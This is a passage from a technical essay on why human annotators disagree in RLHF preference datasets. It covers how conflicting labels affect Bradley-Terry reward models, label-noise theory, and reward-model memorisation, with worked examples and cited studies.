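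The 39% is easy to misread because a pair counts as divergent even if only one annotator disagrees. If 88% of annotators would choose the same response in any given pair, a random four would still split on about 40% of pairs. The share also tends to rise with the number of annotators per pair, so it doesn't depend only on the responses.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes. The table gives the frequency and an example of each cause.

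| Cause | Example of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Whether "pretend you are a postgresql server" calls for a description or a simulation | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How to lay out a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which bean recipe better imitates the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
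| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
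| Errors in a response | How much a mistake about an algorithm should count | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, which adds to the earlier evidence that annotators prefer longer responses on average. Individual annotators often disagree about how much detail is right, so length can be a source of both shared bias and conflict.

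The causes of disagreement also depend on what the prompts ask for. Safety and differences between refusals are common causes in MultiPref but account for none of the disagreements in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, whereas HelpSteer2 draws mostly on conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

### Taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error, and that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of them. If so, training a reward model as if the minority's labels were mistakes discards information about what people want.

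The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they would assign the same causes. Their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. A measure that gives credit for overlapping sets came to 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is respectable for a task with ten possible causes, but it still leaves considerable disagreement about the same pairs. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a frequency of 38% also has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points either way.

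The coders inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, so better agreement between them would not establish those causes. If one response has 356 words and the other 53, length is an obvious candidate, but an annotator may have chosen for another reason or clicked the wrong button. The researchers also coded only diverging pairs. If differences in length are just as common where annotators agree, finding them in diverging pairs does little to explain why people disagreed.

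The list also has no category for annotator mistakes. Its "Errors" category covers hallucinations and other faults in the responses, and a careless click cannot be detected from the text. The coding can therefore show that a disagreement has a reasonable explanation, but not how often that explanation is correct.

Other evidence suggests that mistakes and oversights cause many contradictory labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement was about 95%. Discussion should rarely resolve firm differences in taste, so many of the original disagreements probably came from oversights or different readings of the task. However, some researchers may have given in to their colleagues, and summaries leave less room for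 taste than open-ended requests do.

In the same paper, taking the majority label of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote should partly cancel random error. But if each labeller had independently matched the researchers 72% of the time on every pair, a majority of three would have matched them 81% of the time. The smaller gain could mean that labellers shared some errors, that some pairs were harder than others, or that the researchers made mistakes too.

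Researchers can also fit a model that assumes disagreement is error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is. The average was 0.617 in HelpSteer2 and 0.646 in MultiPref, where most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores in MultiPref came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs. But someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones could also get a low score, so a low score doesn't prove that the disagreement was error.

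Annotators may also have different ideas of what they are judging. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of three people, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable. Each could label carefully and consistently and still disagree with the others. Their tastes may not differ, since all three might agree if the instructions named the quality to judge.

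Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that not all disagreement is random error. Their claim that most disagreement reflects taste is plausible, but testing it would require asking annotators for their reasons or showing them the same pairs again.

### Experts and crowdworkers

If different groups want different things, the labels will depend on whom a developer hires. MultiPref can be used to test this because two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026) compared the two groups. To avoid breaking ties within a group, its main analysis used only the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers.

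The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. A smaller comparison on another dataset, MT-Bench, gave similar results. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 sets of judgements and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

Jha describes the 9.2% as a minimum because groups are more likely to be unanimous on easy pairs. Across all 10,461 pairs, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties within a group are broken. The two experts who judged the same pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

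These results don't establish that experts as a group want something different from crowdworkers. If all four annotators came from one population in which 82% would choose the same response from each pair, then, ignoring ties, the two experts would still disagree with the two crowdworkers on about 9% of the pairs of responses where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. A useful check would be to regroup the annotators, with one expert and one crowdworker in each group, and see whether the number of reversals falls, but Jha doesn't report one.

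Three language models acting as judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which is some further evidence that the two groups differ. Jha first attributed the size of this gap to noisy labels, but withdrew the explanation when the more consistent judges showed a smaller gap.

Averages can hide these conflicts. When Jha used the labels to rank six models by win rate, experts and crowdworkers gave the same order. Labels that favour a model on one pair and count against it on another largely cancel in its overall win rate. The agreement also depends on ranking only a few models. Jha estimates that changing the group of annotators would move at least one model 28% of the time in a ranking of six, and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten. A reward model learns from individual labels instead of a few averages. Jha expects the choice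 of annotators to affect it more, but did not test this.

### How datasets hide conflict

Most preference datasets would not allow a comparison like Jha's. Many have only one annotator per pair, so opposite labels on the same pair can't occur. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes experiments that simulate typical RLHF training data by keeping one of MultiPref's four judgements per pair, chosen at random. With one label per pair, disagreement between people appears only as conflict between similar pairs, where it is much harder to detect. A few prolific annotators can also make a dataset look more consistent than the wider population would be. In Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data.

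Developers often release only the vote or average of several annotators' judgements. MultiPref's official labels use the majority vote, so a 3–1 split looks the same as a unanimous choice. HelpSteer2 originally came with only average scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) welcomes the later release of its individual annotations and calls on other developers to release theirs. Even individual annotations must be linked to annotators before anyone can follow one person's judgements across pairs. Jha ruled out HelpSteer2 partly because it lacked annotator identities.

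Developers also remove disagreement before release. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons where the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference, and these are the pairs on which a second person would be most likely to disagree. HelpSteer2 went through much heavier filtering, which changed the weighted kappa for helpfulness scores as follows:

| Stage | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 |
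| After clearer guidelines, quality checks and removal of dissenting annotations | 0.706 |
| After removal of pairs with large remaining disagreements | 0.791 |

The clearer guidelines may have improved people's judgements, but the other steps raise kappa by removing disagreement. Three people first scored each response, and two more joined if the scores were far apart. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth needed the extra two. As with HelpSteer3-Preference, the researchers then kept the three annotations that agreed most. If there were only two possible labels, at least three of any five votes would match, so this procedure would produce perfect agreement even if all five people had guessed. HelpSteer2's five-point scale makes the effect less extreme.

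The final step removed about 10% of the samples. By then, the filtering had excluded around half of all annotations. The researchers acknowledged that some of the remaining disagreements reflected subjectivity or individual preference, and chose their cutoff as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the majority judgement. In PluriHarms, more consistent annotators rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The people removed may have been careless, but they also tended to be more permissive, so the remaining labels reflect a stricter standard of harm.

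## Why a decision boundary cannot separate conflicting pairs

Suppose annotators care about only two qualities of a response, its accuracy and its length. Two numbers then describe any preference pair: the accuracy of response A minus that of response B, and the length of A minus that of B. If a graph has the accuracy difference on its horizontal axis and the length difference on its vertical axis, each pair is a point on it. A linear reward model gives each quality a weight and predicts that the annotator will choose A when

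w(accuracy) × accuracy difference + w(length) × length difference > 0

Its decision boundary is a straight line through the origin, the point where the two responses are level on both qualities.

### Easy pairs and conflicting pairs

In the top right quarter of the graph, A is both more accurate and longer. In the bottom left quarter, B is both more accurate and longer. All models with two positive weights make the same predictions for these easy pairs. In the other two quarters, one response is more accurate and the other is longer, so the prediction for these conflicting pairs depends on the slope of the boundary.

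Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that weighting any two qualities by α and 1 − α gives a decision boundary with slope −α/(1 − α). They test this on UltraFeedback, using its 0 to 5 scores for truthfulness and following instructions, with weights of 0.25 on truthfulness and 0.75 on instructions. If response A is 4 points more truthful than response B but 1 point worse at following instructions, the true reward gap is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, so A should win. A model that has learned weights of 0.15 and 0.85 gets a gap of −0.25 and picks B. If A scored higher on both qualities, the model would still pick A with those wrong weights.

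Only conflicting pairs show where the slope should be, and they can be scarce. If the two differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, conflicting pairs make up a share of

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The share of conflicting pairs is 50% when the qualities are unrelated, 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied the effect of this scarcity by training reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, each set with a different correlation between the qualities. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and then on conflicting pairs alone.

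| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem barely affects results on the ordinary test, because a highly correlated test set contains few conflicting pairs. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, which is closest to the third row. Even in the first row, accuracy is about 5 points lower on conflicting pairs, perhaps because opposite differences partly cancel and leave a smaller reward gap.

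A formula supplied all the labels in this experiment, with ties broken at random, so there was a correct slope. Learning it was difficult because the models had too few useful pairs. When annotators disagree about which quality matters, adding more pairs is not enough.

### Two groups of annotators and one set of labels

Suppose 60% of annotators judge only by accuracy and 40% judge only by length. Each annotator picks the response they judge worse by mistake 5% of the time. A developer assigns annotators to pairs at random and collects many labels. Half of the pairs are conflicting, and for simplicity, every difference in accuracy or length is +1 or −1.

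The boundary for people who judge by accuracy is the vertical axis, and the boundary for people who judge by length is the horizontal axis. Each line would predict 95% of its own group's labels. The two lines predict the same label for every easy pair and opposite labels for every conflicting pair, so no single line can fit both groups' labels.

On easy pairs, 95% of all annotators choose the response that is better on both qualities. On conflicting pairs, the more accurate response gets 95% of the votes from the accuracy group and 5% from the length group:

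0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

A classifier whose only inputs are the two differences can do no better than always predict the majority choice. It then mispredicts 5% of labels on easy pairs and 41% on conflicting pairs. The average of these, 23%, is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on new labels with these inputs. Conflicting pairs account for 20.5 of the 23 percentage points.

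A curved boundary cannot separate the conflicting pairs, because opposite labels fall on the same point of the graph and a classifier can make only one prediction there. A large neural network takes the full text of the responses as input, so it could separate the training labels by memorising incidental details, such as a turn of phrase that appears in only one answer. This would raise its training accuracy above 77%, but those details would not predict how the next annotator judges.

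### Agreement between annotators is not the ceiling

Two annotators picked at random agree on an easy pair 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) and on a conflicting pair 51.6% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). Overall they agree 71% of the time, 6 percentage points below the ceiling of 77%.

The figures differ because the best classifier always gives the majority answer, while a second annotator sometimes gives the minority one. If a share p of annotators chooses the more popular response, the classifier matches a random annotator with probability p, and a second annotator matches with probability p² + (1 − p)². The classifier's advantage is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is zero only if annotators are unanimous or evenly split. A reward model can therefore predict a person's labels better than another person can, even if it is no better at judging quality.

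If annotators agree at a rate a, the best possible accuracy lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. OpenAI's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the best possible accuracy on their labels is between 72.6%, if the disagreement was concentrated in evenly split pairs, and 84%, if it was spread equally across all pairs.

Narrowing the range requires several labels per pair, which few datasets have. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that have them, including versions of MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. But a few votes per pair still overstate how much people agree. When four people vote on a pair that would split the population evenly, the winning side gets 69% of their votes on average. Estimating the error directly from those votes would give 31%, when it is really 50%.

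Researchers can correct for this, but the results depend heavily on the method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the lowest possible error on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled for emotion. Its comparison of five models implies a minimum error of about 15% with a conservative estimator and about 38% with another. The best model's error was 38.2%, which is far above the first estimate but about equal to the second. Preference datasets with three or four votes per pair face the same difficulty.

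### The weights that fit both groups

The Bradley-Terry weights for the example come from two equations. On easy pairs the two weights add up, and on conflicting pairs they work against each other. Each total must equal the log-odds of the pooled preference, which is the reward gap that produces that probability:

w(accuracy) + w(length) = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

w(accuracy) − w(length) = ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36

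Adding the equations and halving gives a weight of 1.65 for accuracy, and subtracting them and halving gives 1.29 for length. Length therefore gets 44% of the total weight, although 60% of annotators ignore it. The boundary has a slope of −1.28, so if the differences could take other values, a less accurate response would score higher once its lead in length exceeded 1.28 times its deficit in accuracy.

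The weight on length doesn't help the model predict which response is chosen. A model that ignored length and always picked the more accurate response would also be right 77% of the time. But it would have to give that response the same probability of being chosen, 77%, in easy and conflicting pairs. That is too low for the easy pairs and too high for the conflicting ones, so the model's average loss would be 0.54 instead of 0.44. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the weight on length even though the predicted choices stay the same. A developer who checks only accuracy can't tell these two reward models apart.

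No annotator has these weights. They would be 2.94 and 0 for the accuracy group alone, and 0 and 2.94 for the length group alone. *PEBS* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pooled labels as a fit to the average rater that matches no individual. The pooled reward also differs from the average of the groups' rewards. Averaging the weights in proportion to group size gives 1.77 and 1.18, which would predict that 64% of annotators choose the accurate response on conflicting pairs, but the true figure is 59%. The two differ because pooling labels averages people's choices, and the logistic curve that connects choices to rewards is nonlinear.

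### Near-ties

Labels can also conflict when everyone wants the same thing but the responses are too close to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking the worse response rises as the reward gap shrinks, reaching 47.5% at a gap of 0.1, so the labels closest to the boundary are the least reliable.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) checked this in *S-EPOA* by comparing 1.5-second clips of simulated robots themselves, in tasks where a program computes the true reward. For a running cheetah, for example, the instructions were to choose the faster one or, if the speeds were similar, the one that had travelled further. They made 60 comparisons at each size of the difference in total reward, and the share of correct labels fell as the difference shrank. The researchers knew the tasks well and knew what they were testing. Hired annotators might make more mistakes, but they would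 very likely also find close comparisons harder.

Developers can end up with more near-ties when they try to use annotators' time efficiently. They commonly train several reward models and ask people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Mu and colleagues show, using an approximation, that if the models' estimates are equally noisy, this disagreement grows as the true gap shrinks. The method therefore tends to select the comparisons people are most likely to get wrong.

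For each conflicting pair in the running example, every annotator sees a clear difference in the quality they care about and would make the same choice 95% of the time. Yet the pooled preference is 59%, which is also what a reward gap of 0.36 would produce if all annotators shared one reward and found the responses close. A reward model therefore can't distinguish a divided population from a nearly indifferent one using the pooled labels for such a pair.

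### A missing variable

More information about the annotator resolves the conflict between the groups, but not a near-tie. If the classifier knows which group the annotator belongs to, it can predict the accurate response for one group and the longer response for the other. It is then wrong only when an annotator slips, so the error drops from 23% to 5%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a variable hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion they were judging by and the day of the week. The paper even treats random error as hidden context, since a slip affects the label without appearing in the data. In that sense the remaining 5% has a missing variable too, but nobody could record it in advance. The Bayes error therefore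 depends on what a developer records as well as on how people judge.

The classifier must use the group to change the weights on accuracy and length. Adding a bonus to every score from the length group would leave the reward gap unchanged, because both responses in a pair would receive the same bonus.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much a missing variable reduces accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels correctly predicted 72.6% of new helpfulness labels. When they added the harmlessness labels without marking which criterion each label used, accuracy fell to 68.2%, even though the model had more data. The drop is much smaller than in the running example, probably because the prompt often reveals which criterion the annotator used.

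That clue can also be misleading. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on these comparisons, with each annotator's criterion, helpfulness or harmlessness, as an input. In one version of the training data, each group of annotators judged only prompts from its own criterion's set. The models did well on new pairs of the same kind, but all three had accuracies just below 55% on pairs that combined one set's prompts with the other set's criterion. The training data had no labels showing how a helpfulness judge would treat a harmful request, so the models could not learn this. Accuracy improved as the researchers added more of these combinations to the training data. The labels for the new combinations were synthetic, so the exact figures may not carry over to people. But the result suggests that recording the annotator's group is useful only if both groups judge both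 kinds of pair.

### Flipped labels that leave the boundary in place

Random slips don't necessarily move the boundary. Suppose each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the responses are. If a share p of annotators would have chosen A, the share after the flips is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Randomly flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the majority's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the majority label stays the same as long as ε is below 50%. In the example, randomly flipping an extra 40% of labels would reduce the accurate response's share on conflicting pairs from 59% to 51.8%. The best classifier would still predict the accurate response.

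The flip rate ε can vary between pairs. Annotators may slip more often when the responses are long, for instance. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the best classifier remains the same if the flip rate depends only on the input. This is because the formula above applies to each pair separately. On each pair, ε must be below 50% and the same for a vote for A as for a vote for B.

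These results describe the best possible classifier with unlimited data. A model too simple to fit the altered probabilities may still learn a different boundary. A smaller majority also takes more labels to detect. If the majority's true share is 59%, its lead exceeds the usual 95% margin of error with about 120 labels on conflicting pairs, but if the share is 51.8%, this takes about 3,000.

Im and Li (2025) find the same factor in their analysis of direct preference optimization and related methods, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* The amount of data needed to keep the error low grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic terms. They also show that training requires less data when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example are further apart.

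To test this, they reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in training data about two behaviours. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The positive and negative examples were farther apart for the first behaviour (a distance of 18.3, compared with 5.1 for the second, in their main model). But their theory assumes that the original labels fall into two distinct clusters, one for each answer, so it doesn't cover pairs on which people already split 59 to 41.

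### Flipped labels that move it

The boundary moves when flips favour one kind of response. Suppose a length bias changes 20% of the votes for the shorter response into votes for the longer one, and none the other way. On conflicting pairs, the longer response's share rises from 41% to 52.8% (0.41 + 0.2 × 0.59), so the best prediction is now the longer, less accurate response. This table compares that bias with uniform flips of 40%.

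| Change to the labels | Labels reversed | Votes for the accurate response on conflicting pairs | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 59.0% | 1.65 | 1.29 |
| Reverse 40% at random | 40% | 51.8% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Convert 20% of votes for the shorter response | 6.4% | 47.2% | 1.53 | 1.65 |

Random flips reverse six times as many labels as the length bias does, but they only shrink the weights. The length bias leaves the weights about the same size but changes which one is larger. In this example, any bias that converts more than about 15% of the votes for the shorter response changes the predicted winner.

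Conflicting pairs are so sensitive to this bias because the groups were already split almost evenly. On easy pairs, the better response is also the longer one, so the same bias only raises its share from 95% to 96%.

An order bias doesn't move the boundary if the developer randomises the positions, because the flips are then uniform.

A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) makes the same contrast with 20 features instead of two. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and small random errors reverse labels only when the reward gap is close to zero. The paper describes about 30% of pairs as ambiguous, meaning that the error could change the label, but its stated settings imply that only about 2.5% of labels would change. A separate, biased teacher judges by different weights, made by adding a random vector of length μ to the true weights.

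This tilts the boundary by about 13 degrees at μ = 1, which puts 7% of pairs on the wrong side. At μ = 4.5, where the bias is as large as the true weights, the boundary tilts by 45 degrees and puts 25% of pairs on the wrong side.

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most methods for handling label errors assumed that an example's features don't affect its chance of being mislabeled. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) argues that any robustness test that makes this assumption is optimistic, because label flips aimed at particular inputs can create a new decision boundary.

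A single noise rate can hide this difference. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Bai and colleagues' data are noise. In the running example, a developer who took accuracy as the ground truth would count 23% of labels as noise, but the rate would be 5% on easy pairs and 41% on conflicting ones. Most of the labels counted as noise would be deliberate choices by people who prefer longer answers, so results about uniform flips would be of little use for understanding such a dataset.

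### Why perfectly consistent labels are also a problem

Conflict makes the boundary hard to place, but without some conflict the Bradley-Terry model can't set the scale of the reward. If annotators choose A over B nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they choose A 99 times out of 100, it is about 4.6. If they always choose A, there is no best-fitting gap, because a larger one always fits better. The loss per label falls from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it reaches zero only at infinity.

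Ford's 1957 condition for many items (as restated in Bong and Rinaldo's 2021 paper, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*) is that the scores have a unique finite solution only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Suppose the labels on three responses are A over B, B over C, and A over C. A has never lost, so its score rises without limit. Adding one contradictory label, C over A, makes the best-fitting scores finite, at about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C.

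Meeting the condition can take many labels. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of finite scores when annotators compare every pair equally often. For ten responses with no preference stronger than 95%, 147 labels per pair guarantee at least a 95% chance of finite scores. The bound is conservative, so far fewer labels may be enough, but a typical preference dataset has only one per pair. If each response had its own score, the scores in such a dataset would always diverge. Shared features prevent this by letting a label on one pair contradict a label on another.

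Albert and Anderson extended the analysis in 1984 to logistic regression in general, which covers reward models that use features. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) applies these results to paired comparisons. Under complete separation, some set of weights predicts every label correctly, and the fitted probability of each observed choice approaches 1. If all annotators in the running example judged by accuracy and made no mistakes, the data would be completely separated and the weight on accuracy would grow without bound.

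In quasi-complete separation, some choice of weights predicts part of the labels correctly and gives a gap of zero for the rest. This would occur if both groups remained but nobody slipped. Annotators would be unanimous on easy pairs, so the sum of the two weights would go to infinity. On conflicting pairs they would split 60 to 40, which fixes the difference between the weights at ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. As the weights grow, this difference becomes a smaller fraction of their sum, so length's share of the total approaches half. That share is 41% when annotators slip 20% of the time, 44% at 5% and 46% at 1%. More careful annotators would therefore give length a larger share of the weight, even though no more of them care about it.

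In practice, the scores stay finite because training stops. Each label changes the scores less as the gap between its two responses grows, so the scores grow more slowly long before they become very large. Developers can also penalise large scores. In their theoretical analysis, Siththaranjan and colleagues penalise the squared scores, which guarantees a single finite solution. But if the labels are perfectly separable, the size of the reward gaps depends on the penalty or on when training ended, not on how often annotators chose each response.

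The problem carries over to methods without a separate reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that if annotators would always choose one response over another, the optimal policy under direct preference optimization never produces the rejected one. No finite penalty for moving away from the starting model can prevent this. With one label per pair and a separate parameter for each response, the loss is at its minimum whenever every rejected response has a probability of zero and every chosen response has a probability above zero, however small. The policy could then put nearly all its probability on responses that no annotator has seen.

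## What reward models learn when trained on conflicting labels

The two-feature reward model in the previous section has to get some conflicting labels wrong. A reward model built on a large neural network can memorise them by using details of the text that appear in only one response.

### Memorising contradictory labels

In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one comparison, so some set of scores agrees with all the labels and a network can memorise them.

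In the running example, 60% of annotators judge by accuracy and 40% by length, and the best shared weights give the more accurate response a 59% chance of being preferred on conflicting pairs. The 59% of labels that favour this response each push its score up with a strength of 0.41, and the other 41% each push it down with a strength of 0.59. These pushes cancel, so the weights on accuracy and length stop changing. But a phrase that occurs in only one response gets a push from only one label, and nothing cancels it. Further training therefore fits individual labels through such details, and training accuracy climbs from 77% towards 100%.

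The effect on new pairs depends on how the network generalises. In a bad case, it copies the label of the most similar pair it has memorised. It then matches a new annotator only as often as two annotators match each other, which is 71% of the time in the example instead of 77%. If it gives each copied label a probability of 99%, its average loss on new labels is 1.34, compared with 0.44 for the shared weights and 0.69 for a model that gives every response 50%. Held-out accuracy can therefore fall only slightly while the predicted probabilities become worse than a constant 50%.

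Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate the error in the loss when a single label is used to represent all annotators. Suppose a share p of annotators would choose response A over response B, and the reward model scores A higher by g. The loss is exactly g higher for a label for B than for a label for A, so a dataset with only one label, for A, understates the average loss over all annotators by (1 − p)g. With p = 0.6 and g = 2, the recorded loss is 0.13, but the average is 0.93. Measuring p for each pair would be expensive. For values of p between 0.3 and 0.7, they calculate that a 10% margin of error takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the required confidence.

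A model that relies on shared features partly avoids this problem, because labels for B on similar pairs correct the understatement. Memorisation removes this correction, but developers can limit memorisation by training briefly. For example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went through the data only once in their early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which presents a series of open reward models.

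### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

Checking a reward model's scores on its own training data can reveal which labels it has not learned. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked these scores for HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they then averaged the ten models' reward gaps, meaning the reward for the response labeled as preferred minus the reward for the other response.

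The average gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher. All ten had trained on these labels, and a model that had memorised them would have scored the chosen response higher. On these pairs, at least, the models mostly followed patterns from the rest of the data.

The report gives three examples:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Average gap |
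|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 |
| Setting up an outdoor running routine | A question about the kind of running | A question about the kind of program | 0.003 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | A supposed address | 9.16 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −5.86 gives the recorded choice in the first example a probability of 0.3%.

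Wang and colleagues then checked the scores against GPT-4 on validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on. They sorted the pairs by average gap and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 95.6% of the pairs with the largest gaps and 54.4% of those with gaps near zero. For the most negative gaps, agreement fell to 16.4%, so GPT-4 agreed with the reward models rather than the annotator on more than four in five of those pairs.

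The ten models differed most on pairs with extreme gaps, positive or negative. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong preferences and serious errors make consensus difficult. The models may also use different scales. In the first and third examples, the standard deviation across models is 13% and 11% of the average gap, which is consistent with some models stretching all their scores a little more than others. The models clearly agree on the winner in both examples.

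Lin and colleagues ran a related test on 512 training pairs from HH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 to compare each pair 12 times and sorted the pairs by the absolute size of one reward model's gap. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs and matched the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it did so on more than half of the pairs and matched 83% of the labels. Each fifth has only about 100 pairs, so these figures could be off by around 10 percentage points. The repeated comparisons also measure the consistency of a single model, and people may disagree about a pair even when GPT-4 gives the same verdict every time.

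### Training on one slice at a time

To see what reward models learn from different labels, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by average gap and split them into ten equal groups. They trained a new reward model on only one group at a time and tested each model on the validation set.

Models trained on the two lowest slices did worse than chance. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Models trained on the remaining slices were all useful, although the one trained on the slice with the largest gaps was not the best. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest slices and trained again, accuracy improved.

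Labels assigned at random would leave a model at about 50% accuracy, so accuracy below 50% shows that the lowest slices contain a consistent pattern. The way the slices were chosen partly guarantees this, because a label lands in the lowest slices when it contradicts scores that the dataset as a whole supports. Even if every such label were a random slip, the slices would collect only the slips that went against the majority. A model trained on them would learn the majority's pattern backwards, and reversing the labels would restore it.

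The weaker result for the top slice also makes sense. Its training loss fell faster than the other slices' while its validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned surface patterns. Pairs with very large gaps tend to be easy and don't show how to trade one quality against another. For example, a model that sees a refusal paired with a dangerous answer learns little about choosing between two reasonable refusals.

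This top slice also shows the clearest overfitting in the report, even though its labels conflict the least, so memorisation is not limited to contradictory labels. Wang and colleagues found less overfitting on the full dataset after they corrected or softened suspect labels, which suggests that those labels contributed to it. However, their best-performing version also changed the loss function, so its improvement does not isolate the effect of conflict.

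### The vote cannot tell an error from a minority preference

Wang and colleagues divide preference data into incorrect, ambiguous and normal pairs according to the average gap. "Incorrect" seems fair for the pair in which "That's a tough one." was preferred to a paragraph of study advice, but it is harder to justify for a whole group of pairs.

In the running example, ten models with the best shared weights would give negative gaps to 23% of the labels, and random slips account for only 4 percentage points of this. The similarity to the 25% in HH-RLHF is a coincidence, but the example shows that a dataset could have about that many negative gaps with few mistakes. Reversing all of these labels would make the data look unanimous and remove all evidence that 40% of annotators judge by length.

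Adding more models to the vote would not help. The ten models learned from the same labels and differed only in the order of training, so averaging them removes the effects of that order. It does not remove a consistent bias in the labels, such as one toward long answers, and it cannot recover a preference that the majority outvoted.

GPT-4's agreement is better evidence because GPT-4 did not learn from this vote, but it is still not a neutral standard. If GPT-4 shares the majority's preference for thorough answers, it will agree with the reward models whenever an annotator prefers a short one. To distinguish a mistake from a real preference, researchers would need to know whether the same annotator makes the same choice again, which HH-RLHF's chosen and rejected responses don't show.

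### Reward gaps on divisive pairs

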